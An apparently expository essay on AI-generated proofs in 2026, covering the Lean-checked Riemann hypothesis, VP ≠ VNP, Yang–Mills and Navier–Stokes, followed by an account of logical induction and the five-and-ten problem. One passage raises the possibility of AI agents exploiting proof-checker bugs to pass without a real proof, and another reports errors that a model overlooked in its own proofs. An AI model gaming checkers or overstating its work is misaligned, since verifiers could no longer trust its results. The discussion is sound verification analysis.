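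Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained the line above as a definition, and specialists had gone over it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes each condition in turn to show what it excludes. Without the condition on trivial zeros, the statement is false, because −2 is a zero and its real part is not ½. The condition $s\ne1$ is there because a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, even where mathematicians leave it undefined. David Loeffler omitted this condition when he first announced a formal statement, and Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. Lean's value at 1 is about −0.977, so the condition makes no difference. If the value had been 0, the statement without the condition would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes.

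Alpöge's release proves four more theorems. One restates the result for zeta, and the other three extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, which are sums like zeta with a repeating pattern of coefficients:

$$L(s,\chi)=\sum_{n\ge1}\frac{\chi(n)}{n^s}.$$

Two of the three theorems cover only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1, because $L(s,\chi)$ can have zeros with real part 0. For example, if $\chi(n)$ is 1 for odd $n$ and 0 for even $n$, then $L(s,\chi)=(1-2^{-s})\,\zeta(s)$, and the first factor is zero at $s=2\pi i/\log2$. The statements of all five theorems, together with Mathlib's definition, take up nineteen lines of Lean, few enough for a specialist to read closely.

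### Seventeen million lines

The proof is about 17 million lines long, in 175,187 files, and was released without a paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Eight days before the release, Buzzard had published four questions to ask of any AI-generated Lean proof. Does the statement written in Lean say what mathematicians mean by the theorem? Can other people compile the code? Is that statement really the one the code establishes? And does the proof depend on a bug in Lean?

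The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof passes all four tests. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Comparator and a second tool confirmed that the release proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The full proof, exported as raw data, is about 62 gigabytes. One checker, nanoda, checked it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. An older version of con-leche had returned no verdict because it did not support one kind of definition that the proof uses. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but the verdicts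 come from the checkers, and other people got the same ones.

The fourth question had become more urgent during 2026. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that there was a short spike in such discoveries. Some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit a bug to avoid writing a proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. He nevertheless wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. He had just finished it when the Riemann proof appeared.

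### The idea of the proof

Let $\Lambda(n)=\log p$ if $n$ is a power of a prime $p$, and $\Lambda(n)=0$ otherwise. The proof studies sums over primes such as

$$G(y)=\sum_{n\le y}\Lambda(n)\Bigl(\frac yn-1\Bigr)-y\log y+(1+\gamma)\,y,$$

where $\gamma\approx0.577$ is Euler's constant. The last two terms cancel the main growth of the sum. Apart from a constant and some tiny terms, what remains is one wave for each nontrivial zero $\rho$ of zeta:

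$$-\frac{y^\rho}{\rho(\rho-1)}.$$

The height of this wave grows like $y$ to the power of $\rho$'s real part. If the hypothesis is true, no wave grows faster than $\sqrt y$, and the waves together keep $G(y)$ within about $0.046\sqrt y$ of a constant. A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave growing like $y^{0.6}$.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps:

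1. Build combinations of such sums, with positive weights, and prove that they stay below $x^{1/2+9\varepsilon}$ for every $x$ between $Y$ and $Y^{3/2}$. This has to work for every small $\varepsilon>0$ and for arbitrarily large $Y$.
2. Suppose that some zero has real part greater than ½. Choose $\varepsilon$ so small that the zero's wave grows faster than the limit in step 1. The positive weights prevent the wave from being cancelled, and because a wave goes up as well as down, an upper limit is enough for a contradiction.
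3. Zeta has a mirror symmetry that pairs each nontrivial zero $\rho$ with another at $1-\rho$. A zero to the left of the line would therefore have a partner to the right, which step 2 has ruled out.

Steps 2 and 3 are well understood, but step 1 is hard. Alpöge relates it to an older argument by Sergei Stepanov. Mathematicians have known since the 1940s that a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis holds for equations over finite number systems. Stepanov later proved cases of it by constructing a polynomial that vanishes $m$ times at every solution of the equation. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, counted with repetition, so the number of solutions is at most $D/m$, and a larger $m$ gives a better bound.

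Repeatedly differentiating a polynomial shows how many times it vanishes at a point, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. The new proof instead uses a chain of theta lifts, each of which replaces one more differentiation. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. For a sum over primes up to $X$, Claude proposed a chain of about $\sqrt X$ lifts.

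Alpöge came up with the plan to combine two ideas from a simpler setting, and worked on it with Claude for months. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore joint work, although Alpöge knows the parts Claude supplied least well. In August Anthropic had reported that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis but had found a weaker new result about the zeros while trying.

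### How well people understand it

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which serves as step 1, and reduces that inequality to thirteen simpler claims. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the guide does not fully prove any of the thirteen. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a much shorter derivation that also leaves out the hard arithmetic estimate. So at the beginning of December, people could follow how the estimate implies the hypothesis, but had no readable proof of the estimate. McBurnett quotes Buzzard's summary that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

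The Lean code has shrunk much faster. Volunteers first tried deleting whatever the final theorems did not use, but this removed only about 8 percent, and the trimmed version never compiled. On November 25 Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic released a version they had rewritten with Claude. It proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, and a more readable edition has about 300,000. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the compact edition takes an hour or two on an ordinary one. Only 6.6 percent of the original was the final argument. The rest developed the theory behind it, much of it established mathematics that nobody had yet written in Lean.

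The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share, follow and learn from, so the Lean code isn't one. Their argument reasonably describes what mathematicians want from proofs, but it gives no reason to doubt the theorem. Being readable doesn't by itself make a proof more reliable. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that set out to prove the same result. A specialist had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, several people using AI models had reported problems in it.

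### VP ≠ VNP

Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of another precisely stated conjecture, this one about the determinant and the permanent of a square matrix. Both are sums of products, with one product for each way of picking one entry from every row and column. Half of the products have a minus sign in the determinant, and none do in the permanent. For a 2×2 matrix with rows $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$, the determinant is $ad-bc$ and the permanent is $ad+bc$.

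An $n\times n$ matrix has $n!$ such terms, but the determinant takes only about $n^3$ arithmetic operations. Adding a multiple of one row to another does not change the determinant, so one can turn most of the entries into zeros first. The permanent lacks this property, and known methods take around $2^n$ operations or more. Since the late 1970s, complexity theorists had conjectured that no method computes the permanent with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications in $n$. They write this as VP ≠ VNP and regard it as an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both companies proved the conjecture for ordinary numbers and that both proofs have Lean versions. Lance Fortnow called it the year's most important result in computational complexity so far.

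### What it means for Yang–Mills theory to exist

Yang–Mills theory generalizes the equations of electromagnetism. It is based on a chosen group of symmetries, which for the strong nuclear force is a group of 3×3 matrices. Light, which carries the electromagnetic force, passes through other light almost undisturbed, whereas the carriers of the strong force act directly on one another. "Pure" Yang–Mills theory describes only the carriers, not the quarks they act on.

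Physicists calculate the average value of a quantity $O$ by adding up contributions from every possible field $A$:

$$\langle O\rangle=\frac1Z\int O(A)\,e^{-S(A)}\,dA.$$

The number $S(A)$ measures how strongly the field varies, and $Z$ makes the weights add up to 1. The symbol $dA$ is supposed to be a measure that treats all fields evenly, but no such measure exists on a space with infinitely many dimensions. The formula therefore does not define a mathematical object, although it has led to excellent predictions.

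One can replace space and time with a finite grid and assign a matrix to each edge, so that the integral has finitely many dimensions and is well defined. To recover a theory of continuous space and time, one has to shrink the spacing to zero and enlarge the grid without limit, while adjusting the strength of the force. One also has to define which properties the limit must have to count as a quantum theory.

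Arthur Wightman proposed an answer in the 1950s. His axioms require, among other things, a space of quantum states, a lowest-energy state called the vacuum, agreement with special relativity, and fields that do not influence one another faster than light. In the 1970s Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader found conditions that are easier to test on a limit of grids. They treat time as a fourth direction of space and restrict the averages of products of fields at different points:

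- The averages do not grow too fast as points approach one another.
- Shifting or rotating all the points together changes nothing, and neither does listing them in another order.
- Points that are very far apart become independent.
- If $O$ depends only on the field at positive times, and $\Theta O$ is its mirror image at negative times, then $\langle (\Theta O)\,O\rangle\ge0$.

The last condition ensures that the reconstructed theory has no negative probabilities. Osterwalder and Schrader proved that averages with these properties come from a theory that satisfies Wightman's axioms.

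These axioms describe quantum field theories in general. A theory of particles that never interact satisfies them all, so they do not identify Yang–Mills theory. In their official description of the prize problem in 2000, Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten therefore also required the theory to contain fields that correspond to those of Yang–Mills theory and to agree with physicists' existing calculations at short distances.

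OpenAI's proof shows that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is well defined in four dimensions. A computer checked the proof, and in November a committee of five outside experts accepted it. Expert judgement mattered more here than for the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann results could be stated in nineteen lines, but a formal statement about Yang–Mills theory has to include the symmetry group, the fields, the axioms and the link to known physics. If any of these is wrong, Lean can still accept a flawless proof, but the proof will be about the wrong object. The committee also wrote, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests.

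The second half of the prize problem is to prove that the theory has a mass gap, a number $\Delta>0$ such that every state other than the vacuum has at least $\Delta$ more energy than the vacuum. This half was still open in late November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's article *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). Electromagnetism has no mass gap, because light can have arbitrarily little energy. With a gap, the influence of one point on another at distance $r$ fades roughly like $e^{-\Delta r}$, which fits the short range of the strong force. Once the theory exists, whether it has a mass gap is a precise question, just like where the zeros of zeta lie.

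People spent several decades choosing the definitions and finished before OpenAI's model began. Corrigibility researchers have no comparable list of accepted axioms.

### Which Navier–Stokes problem?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the velocity $u$ of a fluid such as water:

$$\partial_t u+(u\cdot\nabla)u=\nu\,\Delta u-\nabla p+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0.$$

Here $\nu$ is the viscosity, $p$ the pressure and $f$ an external force. Under Charles Fefferman's official description, any one of four results would solve the prize problem. Two are proofs that the flow always stays smooth when no external force acts. The other two are examples in which the flow breaks down, and these may include a smooth external force.

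OpenAI's result of September 2026 is an example of breakdown with a force $f$. Liu objects that this is not the unforced problem, and that experts expected the forced version to be much easier and find it less interesting. It might be easier because one can pick any flow $u$ that speeds up without limit, insert it into the equation, and solve for $f$, which automatically makes $u$ a solution. The difficulty is to choose $u$ so that $f$ stays smooth at the moment when $u$ does not. Such an example counts under Fefferman's rules, but many mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid can break down by itself, so even a carefully written official statement did not quite match the question they cared about.

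A second dispute concerned the Lean code, which runs to about 230,000 lines. Liu reports disagreement over whether the formal statement faithfully captures the informal one. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to OpenAI's written proof. If the formal statement is right, the theorem still holds, because any valid proof of that statement is enough. But the Lean proof then gives no support to the written one, which is the only version people can easily learn from. The Riemann release had no written proof, so it did not have this problem.

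Two months later, on the same day as the Riemann proof, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge announced a solution concerning breakdown without any outside force. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls it stronger than OpenAI's. AI did much of the work. The solution has a Lean library of about 600,000 lines, but Buckmaster and Alpöge had not released the numerical part of the proof when Liu wrote. According to Torres, Terence Tao ranked that day's results by how well people could digest them. He put a proof of breakdown for fluids without viscosity first because people can read it, then the Navier–Stokes proof, which was readable but incomplete, and the Riemann proof last.

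### 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of October 6, which also supplied many of the new Erdős solutions, shows how hard it is to check AI mathematics in bulk. It contained 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems. Liu reports that the manuscripts list OpenAI as the sole author and that about half were unverified at release. OpenAI withdrew three of them within days because of a sign error. The collection includes a theorem about Kakeya sets (sets that contain a line segment in every direction) in four dimensions, and a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that excludes zeros only from a strip near the line where the real part is 1.

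Liu and collaborators built OSVerify, a tool in which one AI agent suggests possible errors and another tests each suggestion. They ran it on eleven of OpenAI's preprints and found mistakes in every one, all of which OpenAI's own model had overlooked. A mistake can be anything from a slip to a fatal gap, so we can't tell from this how many of the theorems are false. But the mistakes do suggest that, without another check, a model's approval of its own written proofs is weak evidence that they are correct.

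Lean offers such a check for part of the collection. Neal McBurnett downloaded every Lean proof in the release and confirmed that each was internally consistent, though he says he doesn't understand any of them. His check doesn't show whether each proof establishes the theorem named in its manuscript. Buzzard noted on November 12 that nobody had yet run the stricter comparison on many of the October results. Dozens of people volunteered for the Riemann hypothesis within a day, but few will do the same for an obscure theorem among several hundred.

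### Shorter proofs

One theorem in the October release ruled out Landau–Siegel zeros. These are hypothetical zeros of certain L-functions at real numbers very close to 1, about as far from the expected line as a zero could be. If they existed, they would disturb the primes so much that other famous conjectures would follow, including that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, quotes Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal: "It's all moot now." He had spent decades trying to prove that the zeros do not exist.

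Within weeks, several mathematicians had posted simpler proofs. Ben Green of Oxford found one by talking to OpenAI's Astra model, and wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Tao called Green's proof particularly elegant. Jacob Pescador, Roelof van Dijk and Kevin Barreto, the Cambridge undergraduate who had worked on Erdős problems, modified it with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Barreto's version is three pages long. He says he was aiming for more elementary tools, and the shorter length was a side effect.

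Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who wrote another of the new proofs, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks a model for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks it more questions when he gets stuck. This is slower than accepting a checked proof, but afterward a person can explain the argument.

Tao argues in a lecture quoted by McBurnett that mathematicians should give less credit for being first and more for "proof digestion". He thinks the most valuable stage is when a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". A program can measure a proof's length, but it has no test for whether the proof is the right one. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) extends the point to whole research programmes. When a hard theorem took years of work, its difficulty served as a rough measure of its value. Now that proofs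 take so much less work, mathematicians have to decide openly which questions deserve attention. Braverman thinks that no machine can decide what matters to people, even if it becomes good at proposing questions.

### Who had the idea?

The committee's complaint about Yang–Mills was that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work. Complaints about unpublished work are harder to settle. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with Lean proofs. One showed that a non-sofic group exists, meaning a group that finite arrangements cannot approximate in a certain sense. Liu reports that researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work.

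The September result on Navier–Stokes led to a similar dispute. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that Buckmaster had posted hours before OpenAI's announcement. His post described his interactions with OpenAI and his progress with Alpöge, which built on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

Lean can't show where a proof's ideas came from, because it only checks whether the proof is valid. Two groups can also reach the same idea independently, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with 3-SAT. To determine whether an idea was reached independently, outsiders would need the prompts, the model's working and some account of its training data. The source of an idea also matters when measuring a model's abilities, because the name of a promising approach is, in Gowers's terms, a short but very valuable hint.

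## Logical induction: an agent-foundations problem solved by a definition

With Yang–Mills theory, people had to decide what would count as a solution before anyone could prove that one existed. Agent foundations had a similar success with the problem of how a reasoner with limited time should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it can't yet prove or refute. In 2016 five researchers at MIRI proposed a criterion for doing this well and proved that a computer program can meet it.

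### Uncertainty about a fixed fact

If asked for the $10^{100}$th decimal digit of π, most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about one tenth. The digit is not random, as Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*. It has a definite value, and we are uncertain only because nobody can compute that far. Mathematicians often make such estimates. For example, before trying any divisors of a large number $N$, they can reasonably give it a probability of $1/\ln N$ of being prime, which is about 1 in 230 for a number with 100 digits.

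*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) compares two reasons we might not know what a computer will output. The input may depend on a coin toss we did not see, in which case we have to look at the coin. Or we may know that the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, but not have done the calculation. We can then find the answer just by thinking.

Ordinary probability theory handles the coin but not the digit. It requires that if $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ is at least as probable as $A$. Suppose the digit is a 7. In logic, every statement implies every true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and we are required to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. I. J. Good had recognized this problem by 1950. The problem matters for agent foundations because an agent smaller than its world has to predict programs it cannot run to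 the end, possibly including itself.

### Earlier answers

Garrabrant and his co-authors write that "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution" to this problem. Researchers had instead collected properties that a good reasoner should have, and the paper lists 17 of them. Earlier proposals had some of these properties and lacked others:

- In 1964 Haim Gaifman defined a *coherent* assignment, which gives theorems probability 1, gives refutable statements probability 0, and adds up the probabilities of statements that exclude one another. It allows uncertainty about statements that the axioms leave undecided, but none about the digits of π.
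- *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), by Marcus Hutter and three co-authors, describes a coherent assignment that also generalizes from examples. As a reasoner sees more and more cases of a universal statement confirmed, its confidence in the statement approaches certainty. Abram Demski and Will Sawin, who later simplified the unit-distance disproof, showed that no program can even approximate this assignment.
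- Demski's own proposal of 2012 is a program whose probabilities become coherent in the limit. But coherence in the limit puts no constraint on any earlier time. A reasoner could be 100 percent sure that a program outputs 0, and also 100 percent sure that it outputs 1, until the day it finishes running the program.

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) gave a precise test for reasonable beliefs before the limit. It uses a sequence of numbers that starts with 27 and $3^{27}$, or about 7.6 trillion. The next number is a tower of 3s, each the exponent of the one below, 7.6 trillion levels high. By a pattern known as Benford's law, about 30 percent of such numbers should start with the digit 1. A program passes the test if it assigns probabilities quickly and its probability that the $n$th number starts with a 1 approaches $\log_{10}2\approx0.301$. The online post *Asymptotic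 Logical Uncertainty* describes a failed attempt modelled on Solomonoff's predictor. The 2015 paper gives an algorithm that passes.

Scott Garrabrant, who had proposed the Benford test, now had one algorithm that passed it and another that became coherent in the limit. He spent about ten months looking for a single algorithm that did both. In February 2016, he noticed that the two properties were special cases of a third, which concerns how much a gambler can win by betting at the algorithm's probabilities. The gambler starts with a finite amount of money, sees the probabilities each day and bets whenever he likes. If the probabilities fail the Benford test, one kind of gambler can win an unlimited amount, and if they are incoherent in the limit, another kind can.

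### The criterion

The criterion treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75 percent. The definition uses four terms:

- A *market* is a program that sets a price between 0 and 1 for every statement on each day $n=1,2,3,\dots$
- A *deductive process* is a program that publishes a growing list of proved statements. On day $n$, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most $n$ characters.
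- A *trader* is a program that produces a strategy each day for buying and selling shares at that day's prices. It has to write the strategy down in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with $n$. The number of shares it trades must also vary continuously with the prices, without sudden jumps.
- A *plausible world* on day $n$ labels every statement true or false in a way that agrees with that day's list and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

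Let $T_i$ be the trade on day $i$, including the cash paid or received. In any plausible world $\mathbb W$, everything the trader has bought and sold so far has a definite value. The trader *exploits* the market if the set of values

$$\bigl\{\,\mathbb W(T_1+\dots+T_n)\;:\;n\ge1,\ \mathbb W\text{ plausible on day }n\,\bigr\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A market is a *logical inductor* if no trader exploits it.

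For example, suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most five dollars. From then on its profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose neither $A$ nor $B$ is provable, but "$A$ or $B$" is. A trader who buys ten shares of $A$ at 20 cents and ten of $B$ at 30 cents spends five dollars. Once "$A$ or $B$" is on the list, the shares are worth at least ten dollars in every plausible world. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat the purchase forever.

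Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had used a similar idea to justify ordinary probability theory. They argued that a rational person's probabilities should never allow a bookmaker to offer a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose the person money. This is too much to ask of someone with limited time, because a bookmaker can do so with just one theorem that the person does not know. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Ellery Eells in 1990 called for a weaker condition. The new criterion weakens the original condition by considering only bookmakers who calculate efficiently and by letting them win a limited amount.

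### How to build such a market

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. Their program sets the prices in four steps:

1. **List the traders.** No program can reliably tell which other programs are efficient. The construction therefore goes through all pairs of a program and a polynomial, and stops each program when it has used the number of steps that its polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, it makes no trade that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list.
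2. **Give them budgets.** For each trader and each budget of $b=1,2,3,\dots$ dollars, make a copy whose trades shrink whenever they could lose more than $b$ dollars in total. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so one of its copies has a large enough budget to trade exactly as it does.
3. **Combine them.** Add up all the copies' trades to form one large "trading firm", and give trader number $k$ with budget $b$ the weight $2^{-k-b}$. The firm can lose at most
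$$\sum_{k\ge1}\sum_{b\ge1}2^{-k-b}\,b=2$$
dollars. If any trader makes unlimited profits, the firm gets a fixed share of them, so the firm exploits the market too.
4. **Find prices at which the firm can't gain.** Start with any prices. Raise the price of each statement by the number of shares the firm would buy, or lower it by the number it would sell, but keep it between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under this adjustment.

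Suppose the firm trades in one statement and buys $0.6-p$ shares at price $p$, where a negative number means selling. The adjustment moves every price to 0.6, where the firm does not trade. In general, the firm may still trade at a fixed point, but it can buy only at one dollar and sell only at zero, so it cannot profit from these trades in any world.

The program cannot always find the exact fixed point, so it searches for fractions that come close enough to keep the firm's gain on day $n$ below $2^{-n}$ dollars. The gains from all days add up to less than one dollar, so the firm does not exploit the market. By step 3, no trader does either.

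Brouwer's theorem applies only to continuous adjustments, so traders' purchases and sales must vary continuously with the price. If a trader buys one share whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise, the adjustment moves every price below 50 cents to $1 and every other price to $0, leaving no price unchanged.

### A distant digit of π

Let the $n$th statement be "the $A(n)$th decimal digit of π is a 7", where $A(n)$ grows extremely fast. Its first three values are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is far too long to write out. The statements are quick to write down, but working out whether they are true soon becomes infeasible. The deductive process eventually proves or disproves each one, though perhaps long after day $n$.

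We have to assume that traders cannot predict these digits, meaning that one tenth of the statements are true in the long run, and that the same holds for any infinite selection of them that a trader could make, even using the market's prices. Nobody has proved this for π. Yuan noted in 2016 that it was still unknown whether its ten digits are all equally common.

Suppose that on infinitely many days $n$, the price of the $n$th statement is 8 cents or less. A trader can buy a share on such a day, wait until the deductive process settles the digit, and then buy another. Its purchases form one of the selections just described, so about a tenth of the statements it buys are true. After 1,000 shares the trader has paid at most 80 dollars and received about 100. Its profit grows without limit, and its losses stay limited because it never holds more than one unsettled share. To satisfy the continuity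 condition, it can buy nothing at 9 cents, a full share at 8 cents, and a fraction in between. This trader exploits the market, but no trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the price can be that low on only finitely many days.

If the price were 12 cents or more on infinitely many days, a trader could profit in the same way by selling. The same argument works for any gap, however small, so the price of the $n$th statement on day $n$ tends to one tenth. Once the digit is known, the price of that statement moves to 0 or 1.

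### Which part was hard

Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to have only two of the 17 properties: a program can run it, and no efficient trader can exploit it. Ten others follow as theorems. Each proof supposes that the market lacks the property and describes a trader that would profit, as in these simplified examples:

| Property | How a trader profits if the market lacks it |
|---|---|
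| The price of each statement settles down | Buys whenever it falls below 40 cents and sells whenever it rises above 60 |
| If exactly one of several statements is true, their prices add up to about a dollar | Buys one share of each when the total is too low and sells one of each when it is too high |
| A statement that the axioms can't refute keeps a price above zero | Buys one share for at most 50 cents, the next for at most 25, and so on, spending at most a dollar in total |
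| If a program can quickly list a series of theorems, the $n$th one has a price near a dollar by day $n$ | Buys underpriced theorems and waits for their proofs |

The property in the last row lets prices become accurate before a proof is available. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general, only for individual inputs by running the program. For large enough $n$, a logical inductor gives a probability close to 1 by day $n$ that the output for input $n$ will be 0, 1 or 2, even if the run takes vastly longer.

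Nobody could have posed these theorems as problems before February 2016, because the object they describe had no definition. This suggests that the definition was the hard part and the proofs were comparatively routine.

The construction complicates this reading. A criterion doesn't solve the problem if no program can meet it, and some combinations of the 17 properties are impossible for any program. The construction also changed the definition. Garrabrant's first version of the criterion did not require traders to react smoothly to prices. But a trader that can react abruptly can make money from any computable market by betting on statements such as "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents". It buys when the price is below 50 cents, because the statement is then true, and sells otherwise, because the statement is then false. Jessica Taylor suggested the continuity condition, which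 she knew from related work. The researchers therefore needed an idea from the existence proof before they had a criterion that a computable market could satisfy.

The proof took much less time to find than the idea. The day Garrabrant had his insight, he and Taylor showed that such a market exists and that smooth gamblers are enough to guarantee both of the older properties. Their first algorithm already had nearly all the properties in the final paper, and the team spent most of the next six months cleaning up the theory. Much of what they needed already existed. Brouwer's theorem was about a century old, Solomonoff had combined an endless list of predictors by giving them shrinking weights, and Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock had used betting markets for machine learning in 2012.

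Work on precise problems also helped to produce the definition. One such problem was the Benford test, which Garrabrant's group tried to pass for about half a year before he found an algorithm that did. The algorithm gave him a second example to compare with coherence in the limit, and the criterion came from asking what the two had in common. In 2014 one could have given a good problem-solver, human or machine, the Benford test, but not the theorem that logical inductors exist, because logical inductors had not yet been defined.

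No proof can show that this is the right definition. The case for it is that one condition implies many properties that people had proposed separately. Dutch book arguments support ordinary probability theory in a similar way. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the work, still calls it a "partial solution".

### Limits

The criterion constrains prices only in the long run. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we set all its prices on day 23 to zero, because traders can gain only a limited amount from one bad day. The criterion therefore doesn't guarantee that the prices on any particular day are sensible.

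There is also no general way to know how long to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for every statement and every margin, a deadline after which the statement's price stays within that margin of a dollar if the statement is a theorem. We could then decide whether any statement is a theorem by searching at the same time for a proof and for a price outside the margin after its deadline. One search would always succeed, because a theorem has a proof, and the price of a non-theorem settles below a dollar and so ends up outside any small enough margin. But no program can decide provability for every statement, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

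The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It runs through all possible trading programs and finds prices by brute force, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe its running time as "abysmal". They compare it to Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which nobody can run but has influenced practical methods. They suggest testing whether approximate prices are useful for a limited subject with a small set of very fast traders.

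A logical inductor can't be made to focus on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. In the comments on Yuan's article, the philosopher David Corfield regretted this, because he wants to know what gives mathematicians reasonable confidence in a particular conjecture, which is often an analogy with something already proved. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the paper, replied that a logical inductor can learn from some analogies. If a program can quickly produce two lists of statements, and the matching statements are usually both true or both false, the prices will come to reflect this. Mike Shulman doubted that many of the analogies mathematicians use can be written as two such lists.

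How to reason about what would follow from something false is still an open question. In 1993 a mathematician could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, some elliptic curves would lack a property called modularity. The theorem was proved in 1994, so assuming it is false now contradicts known mathematics, and anything follows from a contradiction. A logical inductor may well have sensible conditional probabilities before a proof arrives, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee it. An agent that compares its options faces the same difficulty with logical counterfactuals.

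## The five-and-ten problem: counterfactuals about one's own action

An agent that compares two options has to work out what would happen under each, although it will take only one. If it knows its own source code, it may be able to prove which one it will take, and taking the other would then be logically impossible. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It should obviously take the ten, but it is hard to write a program that knows its own code and reliably takes the ten.

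Ordinary probability theory doesn't help an agent that is certain it won't take the ten. The agent gives that action a probability of zero, so it has to divide zero by zero to calculate what it would get by taking the ten.

The agent could search for proofs instead. Demski and Garrabrant describe two short programs that can refer to each other's code:

- The agent $A$ searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if $A$ takes the five, the payoff is $x$, and if $A$ takes the ten, the payoff is $y$", where $x$ and $y$ are 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one with $x>y$, it takes the five. If its time runs out first, it takes the ten.
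- The world $U$ pays out whichever bill the agent takes.

One would expect the search to fail, because the ten pays more. But if the search is long enough, the agent takes the five.

### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", then it can prove $P$ itself. With $\Box P$ standing for "$P$ is provable", this becomes

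$$\Box(\Box P\to P)\to\Box P.$$

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true" only when it can prove $P$ itself. A consistent system therefore can't prove this statement for every $P$, although we might expect it to, as a statement of trust in its own proofs. For example, if the system could prove the statement when $P$ is "0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1.

The proof uses a sentence $\psi$ that refers to itself. The system can prove that $\psi$ is equivalent to "if $\psi$ is provable, then $P$".

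1. Suppose $\psi$ is provable. Then "if $\psi$ is provable, then $P$" is provable too.
2. The system can also prove that $\psi$ is provable, because it can check the proof of $\psi$ step by step.
3. From these two facts it can prove $P$. We assumed that $P$ is true if it is provable, so $P$ is true.
4. We have now shown that if $\psi$ is provable, then $P$ is true. This is equivalent to $\psi$, so we have proved $\psi$.
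5. Since $\psi$ is provable, $P$ follows.

According to Patrick LaVictoire, quoted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), many of the institute's papers cite this theorem because it illustrates the self-reference that arises "when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe".

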